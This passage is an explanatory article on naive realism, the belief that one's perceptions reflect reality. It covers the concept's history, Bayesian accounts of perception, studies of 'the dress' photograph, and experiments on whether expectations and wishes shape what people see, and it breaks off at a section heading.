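# Naive realism: why people take their interpretations for plain facts

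## What naive realism means and where the idea came from

In social psychology, naive realism is the belief that one's own perceptions and judgments reflect things as they are. A naive realist thinks a remark is rude as plainly as a table is square, and that anyone paying attention should agree. Few people would explicitly defend this belief, but it shows mostly in what they expect of others and how they explain disagreement.

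In an invented but ordinary example, Anna and Ben attend the same meeting. Near the end, a junior colleague, Tom, is explaining a delay when the manager says "let's come back to that" and moves on to the next item. Afterwards, Anna says the manager cut Tom off, while Ben says the manager kept the meeting to time. Both would insist that they are only describing what happened, not interpreting it.

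### The three tenets

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described the belief in a 1996 chapter as three linked tenets, which *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) restates. The core conviction is that one perceives objects and events "as they are", so that perception matches reality more or less point for point. Anna does not feel that she is adding anything to the scene, and takes the cutting-off to be as much a fact as the chairs in the room.

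If Anna believes she merely saw what was there, she will expect other reasonable people with the same information to see it too, or at least think that they should. She may know from long experience that Ben will disagree, but she is still a naive realist about the meeting if she thinks he shouldn't.

The remaining tenet concerns what people conclude when the expectation fails. Anna thinks her own reaction is the one the event called for, so she assumes that something about Ben must explain why his is different. In a talk covered in the Harvard Law Record's *Stanford prof Lee Ross shares conflict resolution tips*, Ross listed the usual explanations: the others have not heard the truth, they are lazy or stupid, or they are biased. *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action* (Sherman, Nelson and Ross, 2003) says that people first suppose the other person lacks information and will agree once they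 have it. So Anna tells Ben that Tom had waited all week to raise the delay. When this doesn't change Ben's mind, she starts to suspect a distorting influence, such as his hopes of promotion. Ben, meanwhile, has told Anna that another group had booked the room for three o'clock. When that doesn't change her mind, he suspects that her quarrel with the manager last spring is influencing her.

The manager may well have been rude, and Anna can be a naive realist even if her judgment is correct. She can also be one while acknowledging that she has a history and loyalties. Sherman and colleagues point out that people in political disputes sometimes admit that experience has shaped their views, but they see their own experience as a source of insight and their opponents' experience as a source of distortion.

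### From Ichheiser to Ross and Ward

The émigré psychologist Gustav Ichheiser described most of this idea in 1949. He wrote that people are perplexed to find that others see the world differently, and explain the difference by assuming that those others have "some basic intellectual and moral defect" that stops them from seeing things as they really are. His work had little influence at the time, though Ross and his collaborators later quoted this passage repeatedly.

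The label is also older than the research programme. In his 1952 textbook *Social Psychology*, Solomon Asch remarked that others had "aptly described" the everyday attitude to perception as naive realism, and he summed it up as "Things are what they appear to be". He denied that this attitude describes how people come to know their surroundings. Ross and his colleagues, who are often credited with coining the term in the 1990s, took over the existing name and attached to it a set of claims about social life that psychologists could test. Some researchers had meanwhile written about much the same thing under the name "phenomenal absolutism".

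Asch added to the idea in 1940 by arguing that two people in a dispute may each be responding to a "different object of judgment". Anna is condemning a snub, while Ben is approving of punctuality. They could agree entirely about both snubs and punctuality and still quarrel, because each assumes that the other is judging the same thing.

Psychologists now use the word construal for a person's understanding of what a situation, act or remark is and means. Dale Griffin and Lee Ross used the concept in a 1991 chapter on construal and misunderstanding, and *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) explains what was new in it. The idea that construal matters was already familiar. Jean Piaget and Frederic Bartlett had discussed in the 1930s how mental structures guide interpretation, and Asch and Kurt Lewin spent decades urging psychologists to attend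 to the situation as the actor understands it. Griffin and Ross added that people fail to recognize their own understanding as a construal, and so make too little allowance for construal when they explain or predict what others do. Naive realism refers only to this failure to recognize one's own construal. A person can know that opponents interpret events, and even exaggerate how much they do, while believing that he simply sees the facts.

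In the 1970s Ross coined the phrase "fundamental attribution error" for the habit of explaining behaviour by character and overlooking the situation. That finding made his name, but he came to think naive realism was more basic. In his career retrospective, *From the Fundamental Attribution Error to the Truly Fundamental Attribution Error* (2018), he argued that the truly fundamental error was what he called the illusion of superior personal objectivity.

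### Five steps from event to report

"She cut him off" and "she kept to time" are both reports, and a report comes at the end of a sequence. The sequence can be divided into five steps, and two people can differ at any of them.

| Step | What it is | How Anna and Ben could differ there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory input | The light and sound that reach the eyes and ears | Anna sat facing the manager; Ben could see only the back of her head |
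| Percept | What a person consciously sees or hears | The same tone of voice sounds sharp to Anna and brisk to Ben |
| Construal | What the person takes the act to be and to mean | Anna takes it as silencing Tom; Ben takes it as watching the clock |
| Judgment | The conclusion the person draws about it | Both think that the manager was watching the clock, but only Anna thinks it unfair to Tom |
| Spoken report | What the person tells others | Ben privately thinks it unfair too, but defends the manager out of loyalty |

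The idea of a chain from the world to the mind is an old one in psychology. Fritz Heider, another founder of the field, asked in his 1920 dissertation why people attribute the qualities they sense, which are in the mind, to objects outside it. His answer, as Malle and Ickes (2000) recount, was one of the first causal theories of perception. He explained how the properties of physical things produce percepts through media, such as light, that carry information about those properties to the perceiver.

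The division is a simplification, because interpretation also seems to influence perception. On the Bayesian account, the visual system combines incoming signals with prior expectations, and psychologists still argue about whether beliefs and wishes can directly alter what people perceive. It may be hard to tell whether Anna heard a sharp voice and concluded that the manager was silencing Tom, or decided that first and then remembered the voice as sharp.

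Still, it helps to distinguish the steps, because different disagreements are settled in different ways. A recording from a better seat might resolve a difference in input, but it would probably not help two people who agree on every word and gesture and disagree about what the gesture meant. The reports alone do not show at which step the difference arose. If Anna thinks her report came directly from the event, she overlooks the steps in between. She is then likely to blame Ben's attention or motives and miss the possibility that he construed the moment differently in good faith.

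### The philosophers' naive realism

Philosophers today usually use "naive realism" in a different sense, for one form of direct realism. Direct realism is the theory that in seeing we are aware of objects themselves, not of mental images of them. Its rival, indirect realism, holds that we see a tomato by being aware of an image, or "sense-datum", that the tomato causes in the mind. Naive realism adds to direct realism the claim that a perceptual experience consists in a relation of conscious acquaintance between the perceiver and the thing perceived. *Naive realism and the science of illusion* defends the theory against the old objection that it cannot accommodate illusions, arguing that a simple, empirically grounded model of illusion fits it well.

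Direct realism is a theory of what seeing is, while the psychologists' claim is about what people believe about their own perceptions and judgments, and how they treat people who do not share them. Either could be true without the other. If direct realism is correct, Anna was aware of the manager herself rather than an inner picture of her, but the manager may or may not have been rude. If indirect realism is correct, Anna may still treat her judgment of the manager as plain fact, as most people presumably would.

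From here on "naive realism" has the psychological sense unless the text says otherwise.

### What laypeople think seeing is

Philosophers on both sides of the debate over direct realism have long assumed that common sense is direct realist, and many infer that the burden of proof lies with anyone who denies the theory. This assumption could seem to explain why people trust their judgments, and to imply that learning about the eye and brain would weaken that trust.

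Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2026), in *Direct or Indirect Realism*, tested the assumption with a questionnaire they built to measure the two views separately. In the first study, 500 British residents, none with a university education in natural science, psychology or philosophy, rated their agreement with 48 statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements described seeing just the orange when you look at an orange, while opposing statements described seeing a mental image of a tomato, and not just the tomato, when you look at a tomato. Other opposing sets covered whether a viewer consciously works out what an object is, and whether you learn from seeing a potato that it is a potato or only that it looks like one. Participants then judged short animations. In one, an arrow travels from an apple to an eye and nothing else happens. In another, after the arrow arrives, a screen showing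 an apple appears inside the head, and then cogs turn. A second study gave 319 people a shorter version.

Neither view had a claim to be *the* common-sense one. Counting a person as holding a view when their average agreement with it was above the midpoint of the scale, Fischer and colleagues obtained these proportions:

| | First study (500 people) | Second study (319 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct realism only | 43% | 31% |
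| Indirect realism only | 34% | 24% |
| Both | 13% | 23% |
| Neither | 9% | 22% |

Other ways of sorting the answers put the share of people who agreed with both sets of statements between 13 and 26 per cent. The share rises to between 21 and 31 per cent if it includes people who agreed only with the direct statements but also understood and accepted the animation with the screen in the head. Most of those who agreed with both sets also said, when asked, that the two could not both be true.

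Much of the research checked whether people were making up answers to questions they had never considered, such as whether seeing a banana involves a mental image. Answers grouped in much the same way in both samples. When 93 people answered again four or five weeks later, their two sets of ratings correlated at between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the group of statements, which is good but not outstanding stability. A third study, with 59 people, tested whether the beliefs affect reasoning. Participants read about a brain that a scientist keeps alive in a vat and feeds with the electrical impulses of normal life, then rated how confident they were that this had not happened to them. The more they agreed that seeing tells us only how things look, the less confident they tended to be (a correlation of −0.44), as the researchers had predicted.

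The same people read about John, who hallucinates a tiger in an otherwise empty room, and said whether he "sees a tiger". Of those who leaned towards indirect realism, 69 per cent agreed that he does, compared with 71 per cent of those who leaned towards direct realism. This contradicted another prediction, that believers in mental images would be more likely to say yes.

The evidence that the questionnaire measures real beliefs is fairly good, though it comes from mostly young and well-educated British samples, and the reasoning test was small. It is less certain why people hold both views. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the direct view comes from everyday knowledge of what happens when someone looks at something. They propose that the indirect view is a by-product of the brain's simplified model of its own attention, which includes an observer somewhere in the head who observes thoughts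 and sensations. Their studies did not test this.

### Granting the image and keeping the fact

Suppose Anna believes that seeing involves mental images. She can consistently remain confident in her view of the manager, because an image can be accurate. A photograph of a finish line, for example, can settle who won a race. Her belief is about how information reaches her, and it leaves open whether any particular perception is wrong. It also applies equally to Ben, so it gives her no reason to prefer his view to her own.

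The questionnaire results fit this reading. About 40 per cent of participants in the first two studies accepted some parts of indirect realism and rejected others, so a person may well believe that there is a mental image of the potato and also that anyone who sees the potato knows it is one. The failed prediction about the tiger fits too, because people's general view of vision made no difference to their judgment of that particular case. This evidence is only suggestive, since the tiger question depends partly on how people use the verb "see", and none of the three studies asked about a disputed social event.

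Pronin, Gilovich and Ross make the stronger claim that people cannot escape the conviction that they see things as they are, whatever they learn about perception. Their example is colour. People accept from scientists that the colours they see depend on human sense organs as well as on molecules and light, and that other animals perceive the same surroundings quite differently. Yet they still think that the animals see an altered version of the real colours, and hardly ever think that they do so themselves.

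## How the visual system settles ambiguous input

The light that reaches the eye from a piece of cloth depends on the dye in the cloth and also on the lamp or sky above it. In simplified form, for each wavelength:

light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × share of it that the surface reflects

The retina receives only the product of the light's strength and the fraction of it that a surface reflects. If the product is 0.3, the surface may be a pale cloth reflecting 60 per cent of a dim light of strength 0.5, or a dark cloth reflecting 30 per cent of a light twice as strong. Size is ambiguous too, since a small ball nearby and a large one far away can cast equal images. Vision scientists call working out the scene from its image an inverse problem, and the image alone can't settle it because different scenes can produce the same image.

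People are good at recognising an object's colour even when the lighting changes, an ability called colour constancy. A white shirt looks white at noon, at dusk and under a kitchen bulb, though it sends different light to the eye each time. This works partly because a whole scene contains clues that a single patch lacks, and *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* describes one of them. A white scene under a red lamp and a red scene under a white lamp can have the same average colour. But under the red lamp, redder objects are also brighter because they reflect most of the available light, while under the white lamp colour and brightness are not linked in this way. Experiments suggest that the visual system uses this difference to tell the two scenes apart.

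Such clues narrow the possibilities but do not always leave only one. In 1867 the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that "unconscious inference" settles which of the remaining possibilities a person sees. As Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017) explain in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, this happens automatically whenever someone looks at a scene. Like ordinary reasoning, the inference goes from evidence and background assumptions to a conclusion, but the person is conscious only of the conclusion, which is the percept. When the visual system assumes, say, that the light is coming from above, it processes the signal as it would if that were true, without anyone having that thought.

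### Bayes' rule

Helmholtz's idea now usually takes a mathematical form. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, states how probable a scene S is once an image I has arrived:

P(S given I) = P(I given S) × P(S) / P(I)

P(S) is the prior, the probability of the scene before the present evidence. P(I given S) is the likelihood, the probability of this image if the scene were there. The left side is the posterior. P(I) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all possible scenes, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one. A scene can fit the image perfectly and still be a poor explanation of it. A flawless painted backdrop would produce the same image as a real street, but such backdrops are rare, so their low prior makes them a much less probable explanation.

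For a quantity such as speed, the rule often reduces to a weighted average. Suppose a pedestrian is judging the speed of an approaching car. Cars on this road average 30 mph with a standard deviation of 10, and the pedestrian's senses register 40. If the prior and the sensory error both follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each figure by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

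estimate = (prior precision × prior mean + sensory precision × sensed value) / (prior precision + sensory precision)

At dusk the sensory standard deviation might also be 10. Both precisions are then 1/100, so the two figures get equal weight and the estimate is 35 mph. In good daylight the sensory deviation might be only 5, which gives a precision of 1/25, four times that of the prior. More precise sensory evidence reduces the weight of the prior, so the estimate becomes 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 40 = 38 mph.

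When motion is hard to see, the visual system seems to rely on a prior expectation that things move slowly. Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, cites work by Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli on moving patterns. Slow movement is much more common than fast movement, and people judge speeds to be lower when viewing conditions are poor, as they would if they relied on this prior.

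Still, Bayes' rule describes what an ideal reasoner would conclude, and whether the visual system does anything similar is a separate question. A researcher who can choose the prior after seeing the result can make the rule fit almost any percept. The theory is much easier to test if researchers can find out independently what people are assuming, and preferably change it. They have been able to try both using a bad photograph.

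### Two colours from one photograph

On a February afternoon in 2015, Cecilia Bleasdale photographed a dress in an English shop with her phone. Later that month the picture appeared on Tumblr, and millions of people disagreed about the dress's colours. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015), in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, asked 1,401 people to describe the colours in their own words. Most said either white and gold or blue and black. The dress is blue and black, but the photograph's pixels, viewed on their own, are blue and brown.

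Colour constancy may explain why people see the dress differently. If viewers take the dress to be in shadow, where the light is bluish, their visual system discounts the blue and they see white cloth with gold lace. If they take the light to be warm and yellowish, they see blue cloth, because only quite blue cloth would look even slightly blue in that light. They then see the brownish lace as black lace catching the light.

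Unlike most photographs, the one of the dress can be interpreted in more than one way because of an unlucky combination of colours. Natural daylight varies along a line from blue to yellow, and the colours of the dress vary along nearly the same line. The background is also yellowish. A viewer can therefore attribute the contrast between dress and background either to the dye or to a difference between the light in front and the light behind. When Karl Gegenfurtner and colleagues shifted the picture's colours off the daylight line, making the cloth look pink, for example, observers agreed on the colours.

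A small calculation makes the disagreement less mysterious. The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let the likelihood of the image be 0.6 if the dress is white cloth in bluish shadow and 0.5 if it is blue cloth in warm light. (Likelihoods need not add up to one, because each is the probability of the image under a different supposition.) Two observers share these likelihoods but have different priors:

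| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for white cloth in shadow | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Prior for blue cloth in warm light | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood × prior, white cloth | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Likelihood × prior, blue cloth | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| Posterior for white cloth | 0.42 / 0.57 ≈ 0.74 | 0.18 / 0.53 ≈ 0.34 |

If each observer sees whichever reading is more likely, the first sees white and gold and the second sees blue and black. Neither has reasoned incorrectly or missed anything in the picture.

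The priors could also be much closer together. With these likelihoods, the two readings are equally probable when the prior for white cloth is about 0.455, so an observer with a prior of 0.46 would see white and gold, and one with a prior of 0.45 would see blue and black. *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (2026) develops a mathematical version of this point, in which the photograph lies where the best explanation jumps from one reading to the other. The test used a computer model of images, not people.

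Clearer evidence would lead the observers to agree. If the picture plainly showed the dress in deep shade, the likelihoods might be 0.9 and 0.1. The posteriors for white cloth would then be about 0.95 and 0.79, and both observers would see white. This is presumably why people with different visual histories agree about the colours in nearly every other photograph.

### Do assumptions about the light go with the colours?

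Differences between screens don't fully explain why people saw the dress differently. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, showed the picture to 48 people on the same calibrated monitor in a laboratory with constant lighting. Half saw the dress as more white than blue, and half the reverse. The researchers then cut the picture into squares and shuffled them, using smaller and smaller squares, which removed more of the information about the lighting. The two groups' ratings of how blue the dress looked drew closer together, and with the smallest squares the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, shuffling also destroys the shape of the dress, so the loss of lighting information may not be the only reason the ratings converged.

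In two online surveys, in March 2015 and March 2016, Wallisch asked a total of 13,417 people what colours they had first seen in the dress and whether they thought it was in shadow. In the first survey 59 per cent had seen white and gold and 27 per cent blue and black, and in the second the figures were 56 and 31 per cent. Those who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to have seen white and gold. The share who saw those colours varied with people's beliefs about the shadow by about 20 percentage points in the first survey and about 40 in the second. In the second survey Wallisch also asked whether the light was natural or artificial, and people who thought it was natural were more likely to have seen white and gold. Age had a smaller effect, and the effect of gender was small and unreliable.

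The samples are large and the effects are in the predicted direction, but the results don't show whether people's assumptions about the light came before or after the colors they saw. Participants were recalling their first impression, and they answered the questions about light after seeing the dress. Someone who saw a white dress in a dingy picture could have inferred afterwards that it was in shadow.

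Witzel and colleagues measured observers' assumptions about the lighting in a laboratory and then tried to change them. In their first study, 31 observers adjusted the colour of a disc on a screen to match each of the dress's two kinds of stripe, and later to match the light they thought was falling on the dress. The bluer they made the light, the less blue they made the dress (a correlation of −0.39). The correlation strengthened to −0.72 when the researchers excluded statistical outliers. They think the stronger correlation is closer to the truth, because some people may have matched the light in the background by mistake. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the data, so the weaker correlation is safer to rely on.

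In the second study, Witzel and colleagues pasted a cutout of the dress onto two photographs of a woman, one showing her in shadow with the sunset behind her and the other in full sun in front of a cave. Nine people saw the shaded version and eleven saw the sunlit one, and then all twenty saw the original. Those who had started with the shaded version were more inclined to call the original white and gold, and those who had started with the sunlit version were more inclined to call it blue and black (a correlation of 0.52 between the version and the colours named). The researchers had chosen the backgrounds so that contrast with the surrounding colours would have the opposite effect. This is better evidence that the assumption about lighting affects the colours people see, because they saw the pictures before they judged the original. But the researchers acknowledge that, with twenty people,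 the groups could have differed by chance from the start.

Lafer-Sousa and Conway (2017), in *#TheDress*, again had people match the colours of the dress. A statistical procedure that groups similar answers sorted the matches into two main categories, white and gold or blue and black, with blue and brown as a transitional state. People in the white and gold group inferred a cool light and people in the blue and black group a warm one, as the theory predicts. Lafer-Sousa and Conway also showed people a clarified picture before the original. A clearly blue and black version made people more likely to report the original as blue and black, but a clearly white and gold version made almost no difference. Witzel and colleagues had only compared their two groups with each other, so one of their pictures may have caused most of the difference between the groups.

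Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner (2017), in *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, inserted a ball into the photograph and let observers adjust the light on it until it looked like a white ball in that scene. They concluded that different assumptions about the colour of the light in the foreground can explain the disagreement about the dress's colours. Studies using several methods have therefore found that the colours people see correlate with the light they assume. There is less evidence that the assumption produces the colours, but what there is suggests that it does.

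### Why people assume different light

It is much less clear why one person's visual system treats the light as cool and another's treats it as warm. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway suggested that experience might explain the difference. Early risers, or "larks", spend more of their waking hours in daylight, which is relatively blue, while night "owls" spend more under yellowish electric bulbs. If people expect the light they are used to, larks should see white and gold more often than owls.

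Wallisch found this pattern in both surveys. The more strongly people described themselves as larks, the more likely they were to have seen white and gold, and owls were more likely than larks to think the light in the picture was artificial. The effect was so small that detecting it took a very large sample, and he called it "subtle" in Slate's *Two Years Later, We Finally Know Why People Saw "The Dress" Differently* (2017). He is a fairly extreme owl himself, but first saw the dress as white and gold.

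Lafer-Sousa and Conway call the support in their own data "some, albeit weak". Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*, found no association between the colours people named and their scores on a standard questionnaire about morning and evening habits. With only 52 observers, 46 of whom completed the questionnaire, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Wallisch reported. Sleeping habits seem likely to have a slight connection with the colours people see, but they certainly do not explain most of the disagreement.

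Researchers also disagree about whether the two groups have different expectations in general or only interpret this one picture differently. To measure each person's general assumption about light, Witzel and colleagues asked observers to adjust a plain disc until it looked grey. The settings were unrelated to the colours people saw in the dress (a correlation of −0.02), and the researchers concluded that people form the assumption on the spot as they try to make sense of the scene. But when Feitosa-Santana and colleagues had people adjust a small disc until it looked pure white, those who saw the dress as white and gold put more blue into it. Hesslinger and Carbon also found a slight difference between the groups in how they rated plain patches between white and blue. The three studies used different tasks and small samples, and the question is still open.

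Differences in the eye may contribute. A study of 39 people found more yellow pigment in the retinas of those who saw white and gold, though Wallisch thinks the effect is too small to explain the full range of experiences. He also cites a twin study in which genes explained about a third of the variation.

Betts (2026), in *The Once-Viral Optical Illusion That Stumped Millions Is Easily Explained By Science*, describes a 2024 study of 413 children aged two to ten. Older children were more likely to report white and gold, and so were children who liked leafy green vegetables. The age trend would fit a prior that develops with experience, but many other things change between the ages of two and ten. The link with vegetables is the kind of correlation that surveys easily turn up and nobody knows how to interpret. Despite her title, Betts says researchers still cannot fully explain why people's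 assumptions differ.

### Why the uncertainty and the assumption go unnoticed

In the worked example, the first observer's posterior for white cloth was 0.74, which leaves about one chance in four that the cloth is blue. Yet people looking at the photograph see a white dress rather than a probably white one, and an observer whose posterior was 0.99 would presumably see much the same thing. How definite a percept looks is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence for it.

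The visual system may settle on one reading instead of blending the two partly because each reading is consistent as a whole. Bluish light goes with white cloth, and warm light goes with blue cloth. Averaging two estimates of a car's speed, 30 and 40, gives a possible speed, but blending the two dresses would give a third dress that neither reading supports. Witzel and colleagues also think that the photograph's realism matters. Viewers of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box that seems to face first one way and then the other, can usually learn to flip it, which shows them that it is ambiguous. The dress looks like a photograph of a real thing, which can have only one set of colours, and very few people can flip it at will. In Wallisch's surveys, only about one person in a hundred reported that the colours were switching or ambiguous at first sight. Switching is more common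 over time, and about half of the people in Lafer-Sousa and Conway's study who already knew the picture said that it had changed for them at least once.

People sometimes notice that they are seeing badly, as when a driver in fog knows that the road ahead is unclear. But the dress is clear and in full view, and nothing in the experience makes its colour seem doubtful.

The assumption about the light is just as hard to notice. People are generally poor at judging the colour of illumination, even while their visual systems are compensating for it. Participants struggled when Witzel and his colleagues asked them to describe the light falling on the dress, and one could not answer. People have little reason to practise this in everyday life. Colour constancy usually gives a coherent result, so they notice the shirt and not the light on it, except when two of their own percepts conflict. Someone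 whose jacket looked navy in the shop but looks black at home, for example, will think about the shop's lighting.

With the dress, most people never had a conflict of that kind. What they saw was stable and made sense, and they noticed a problem only when someone else gave a different answer. When someone looking at the same phone says something that seems plainly false, it is natural to wonder whether she is joking or has something wrong with her eyes. Nothing in the experience suggests that the two people may both be making an assumption about a light source outside the frame.

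Learning the dress's true colours afterwards does not necessarily change how it looks. In both Wallisch's surveys and Lafer-Sousa and Conway's work, people who knew the true colours were more likely to see blue and black, but many who had read the explanation still saw white and gold. How far beliefs and wishes can directly alter vision is a separate and much disputed question.

### Whether any perception is accurate

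In the week after the photograph of the dress spread, The Brains Blog's *Philosophers on #thedress* (2015) raised the question of whether it showed that everything is only opinion. A more careful argument for a similar conclusion is that all perception depends on assumptions the incoming signal does not guarantee, so what people see is partly their own contribution, and therefore no perception shows things as they are.

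A percept can be accurate even if the visual system relied on assumptions to produce it, because accuracy depends only on whether the percept matches the scene. Similarly, a mercury thermometer gives correct readings only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Mercury very nearly does, so a reading of 20 degrees can be correct.

A prior makes perception more accurate on average if it suits the surroundings. The pedestrian at dusk senses speed with a standard deviation of 10 mph, so relying on the senses alone would give an average squared error of 100. Combining the sensed speed with the prior halves that to 50, provided that cars on the road really do average 30 mph with a standard deviation of 10. The combined estimate can still be worse in unusual cases. If the car really is doing 40, the estimate of 35 is less accurate than the sensed speed of 40. Beside a racetrack, the same prior would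 be dangerous because it would lead the pedestrian to underestimate how fast the cars were going.

Rose (2022), in *George Orwell, objectivity, and the reality behind illusions*, distinguishes several arguments that vision scientists have made against the idea of accurate perception. One is that all percepts are biased or imperfect to some degree. This may well be true, but some percepts can still be more accurate than others. The pedestrian who judges 38 when the truth is 40 is slightly wrong, but accurate enough to decide correctly to stay on the pavement.

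Another argument is that accurate perception is impossible in principle, either because there is no world independent of observers or because the senses give no access to it. Donald Hoffman, for example, compares the objects people see to icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide the circuits and voltages underneath. Rose replies that many such arguments assume that only fundamental physics describes what is real. He prefers the view that reality has many levels, and that tables, neurons and nation states are as real as particles. On this view, people can see a table accurately without seeing its atoms. He adds that some of these writers undermine themselves by claiming that perception is the only source of knowledge and also that it misrepresents reality, without explaining how they could know that it does.

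The last point is a good argument against anyone who holds both claims. The reply about levels is reasonable, but it depends on a theory of reality that Rose's opponents reject. In his other main argument, Rose draws on Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to warn that people who stop believing in objective facts may stop thinking for themselves and leave the powerful unopposed. This argument is weaker because a belief can be true even if it has those effects.

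People who handled the dress under ordinary light could see that it was blue and black, so those who saw white and gold in the picture were mistaken about the dress. They had not been careless, since the overexposed picture did not contain enough information to settle the dress's color, and Wallisch doubts that there is any one accurate way to see the picture itself. Those who saw blue and black were right about the dress, but they too relied on an assumption about the light, and the picture gave them no better grounds for theirs.

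## Whether beliefs, wishes and attention change what people see

People see different colours in the dress because their visual systems make different assumptions about the light in the photograph, and most viewers had no opinion about that light until somebody asked. Anna, by contrast, knows about her quarrel with the manager, and she may want the manager to be in the wrong. If her opinions and wishes can change how the manager's voice sounds to her, she and Ben may have heard different things in the same room. Psychologists use the term cognitive penetration for a direct effect of beliefs or desires on what a person perceives, and not only on what the person attends to, concludes or remembers.

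Most of the research concerns vision. In their long review *Cognition does not affect perception*, the Yale psychologists Firestone and Scholl (2016) explain what does not count as cognition affecting perception. Someone who shuts her eyes because she wants darkness changes what she sees, but only by changing the light that reaches her retina. The visual system's built-in assumptions don't count either, because they work in the same way whatever the person believes. Two identical grey rectangles can look like different shades against different backgrounds, even to someone who has measured them, just as the dress still looked white and gold to many people who knew it was blue and black.

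Illusions like these show that knowledge often doesn't change what people see, but it might sometimes. Researchers have looked for such effects mostly with pictures that are ambiguous or shown very briefly, where a belief or wish would be most likely to make a difference.

### Red spades and black hearts

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Some cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each student saw five cards, one at a time. The exposures for each card started at 10 milliseconds and grew longer, up to one second, until the student had named the card correctly twice in a row.

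Students took 28 milliseconds on average to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise trick cards. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, but after a second they still had not recognised about one trick card in ten. All but one student at some point mistook a trick card for an ordinary one by getting either the colour or the suit wrong. For example, they might call the red six of spades the six of spades or the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

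Half the students also reported in-between colours for the red spades and clubs, such as brown, purple or "black in red light". Bruner and Postman had painted the cards by hand and had not matched the usual red very well. But they used the same paint on the normal red cards, and only 15 per cent of students gave such answers for those. Sixteen students became thoroughly confused at least once, including one who said "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

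Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving what they do not expect. On the less dramatic Bayesian account, viewers need more evidence to accept a red spade because red spades are rare and so have a low prior probability. This fits the finding that students needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card if it was the first card they saw, but only 84 if they had already seen two or three trick cards. Practice with the device may also have helped, though practice on normal cards alone brought no improvement.

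On either account, it is uncertain whether the students' expectations changed what they saw. A student who makes out the shape of a spade but misses its colour may honestly report a black one, because spades are black. The in-between colours are harder to explain as guesses, since nobody expects a purple spade, but Bruner and Postman noted that colours seen so briefly are unstable. Even if what the students saw did change, the cause could be years of handling ordinary cards rather than anything they believed at the time. Firestone and Scholl attribute similar effects of familiar shapes to a gradual change in the visual system's sensitivity, which they do not count as cognitive penetration.

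There has been little replication. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. They called their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities", so resistance is a doubtful explanation.

### Orange juice or a green smoothie

Bruner was interested in wishes as well as expectations. In 1947 he and a colleague reported that children overestimate the size of coins, and that poor children overestimate it more than rich ones. Later researchers could reproduce the effect only when people judged the coins from memory. Interest in this work had faded by the 1970s.

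Balcetis and Dunning (2006), in *See What You Want to See*, studied the question again with 88 Cornell students. Each student sat in front of two drinks, a fresh orange juice and a lumpy, green, foul-smelling "organic veggie smoothie". The experimenter explained that a computer would pick a letter or a number at random to decide which one they had to drink. For some students a letter meant juice, and for others a number did. The computer then showed, for 400 milliseconds, a figure that can be read as either B or 13, and appeared to crash. The experimenter asked the student what it had shown.

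Balcetis and Dunning left out 25 people, 15 of them because they had noticed that the figure was ambiguous. The other 63 answered as follows:

| | Hoping for a letter (25 people) | Hoping for a number (38 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported B | 18 | 9 |
| Reported 13 | 0 | 23 |
| Reported seeing nothing | 7 | 6 |

Of the 50 who reported a character, 41 named the kind they were hoping for. Some of them may have lied to avoid the smoothie, so Balcetis and Dunning ran several checks. In one, they showed another 28 students an unmistakable B or 13, and every one of them reported it truthfully, even when it meant drinking the smoothie. This only partly rules out lying, because calling a plain B a 13 is a much bolder lie than choosing the convenient reading of an unclear figure.

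Later studies used a drawing that can be seen as either a horse's head or a whole seal. In one of them, a hidden camera filmed the eyes of 79 students as two boxes labelled "farm animal" and "sea creature" appeared on the screen. Among students hoping for a farm animal, 63 per cent looked first at the farm box and 14 per cent at the sea box. Among those hoping for a sea creature, the figures were 31 and 42 per cent. Balcetis and Dunning cite research suggesting that first eye movements happen too quickly for conscious choice. But the students had time to settle on an answer before the boxes appeared, because the drawing stayed on the screen for a second and was followed by half a second of blank screen.

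Another study measured how fast people recognised words such as "saddle" and "blubber". After seeing the drawing, students who wanted a farm animal recognised farm words 318 milliseconds faster than sea words, and those who wanted a sea creature recognised sea words 105 milliseconds faster. Students who did the word task before the drawing appeared showed smaller differences in the same direction (73 and 85 milliseconds), so merely hoping for an animal apparently brings related words to mind. The differences in speed had almost no correlation (0.05) with which animal people said they had seen, so they are weak evidence about what people saw.

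In the cleverest check, 27 students saw the horse–seal drawing while hoping for one kind of animal. After the fake crash, the experimenter said she had made a mistake and that the other kind meant orange juice. Students who were just giving the convenient answer should then have named the animal that now earned them the juice. But all 13 who had hoped for a farm animal still reported a horse. Of the 14 who had hoped for a sea creature, four reported a seal, eight a horse and two nothing. This counts against deliberate lying. The evidence that wishes made a difference is much weaker, because it depends on four people reporting a seal when nobody in the other group did.

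### The El Greco test

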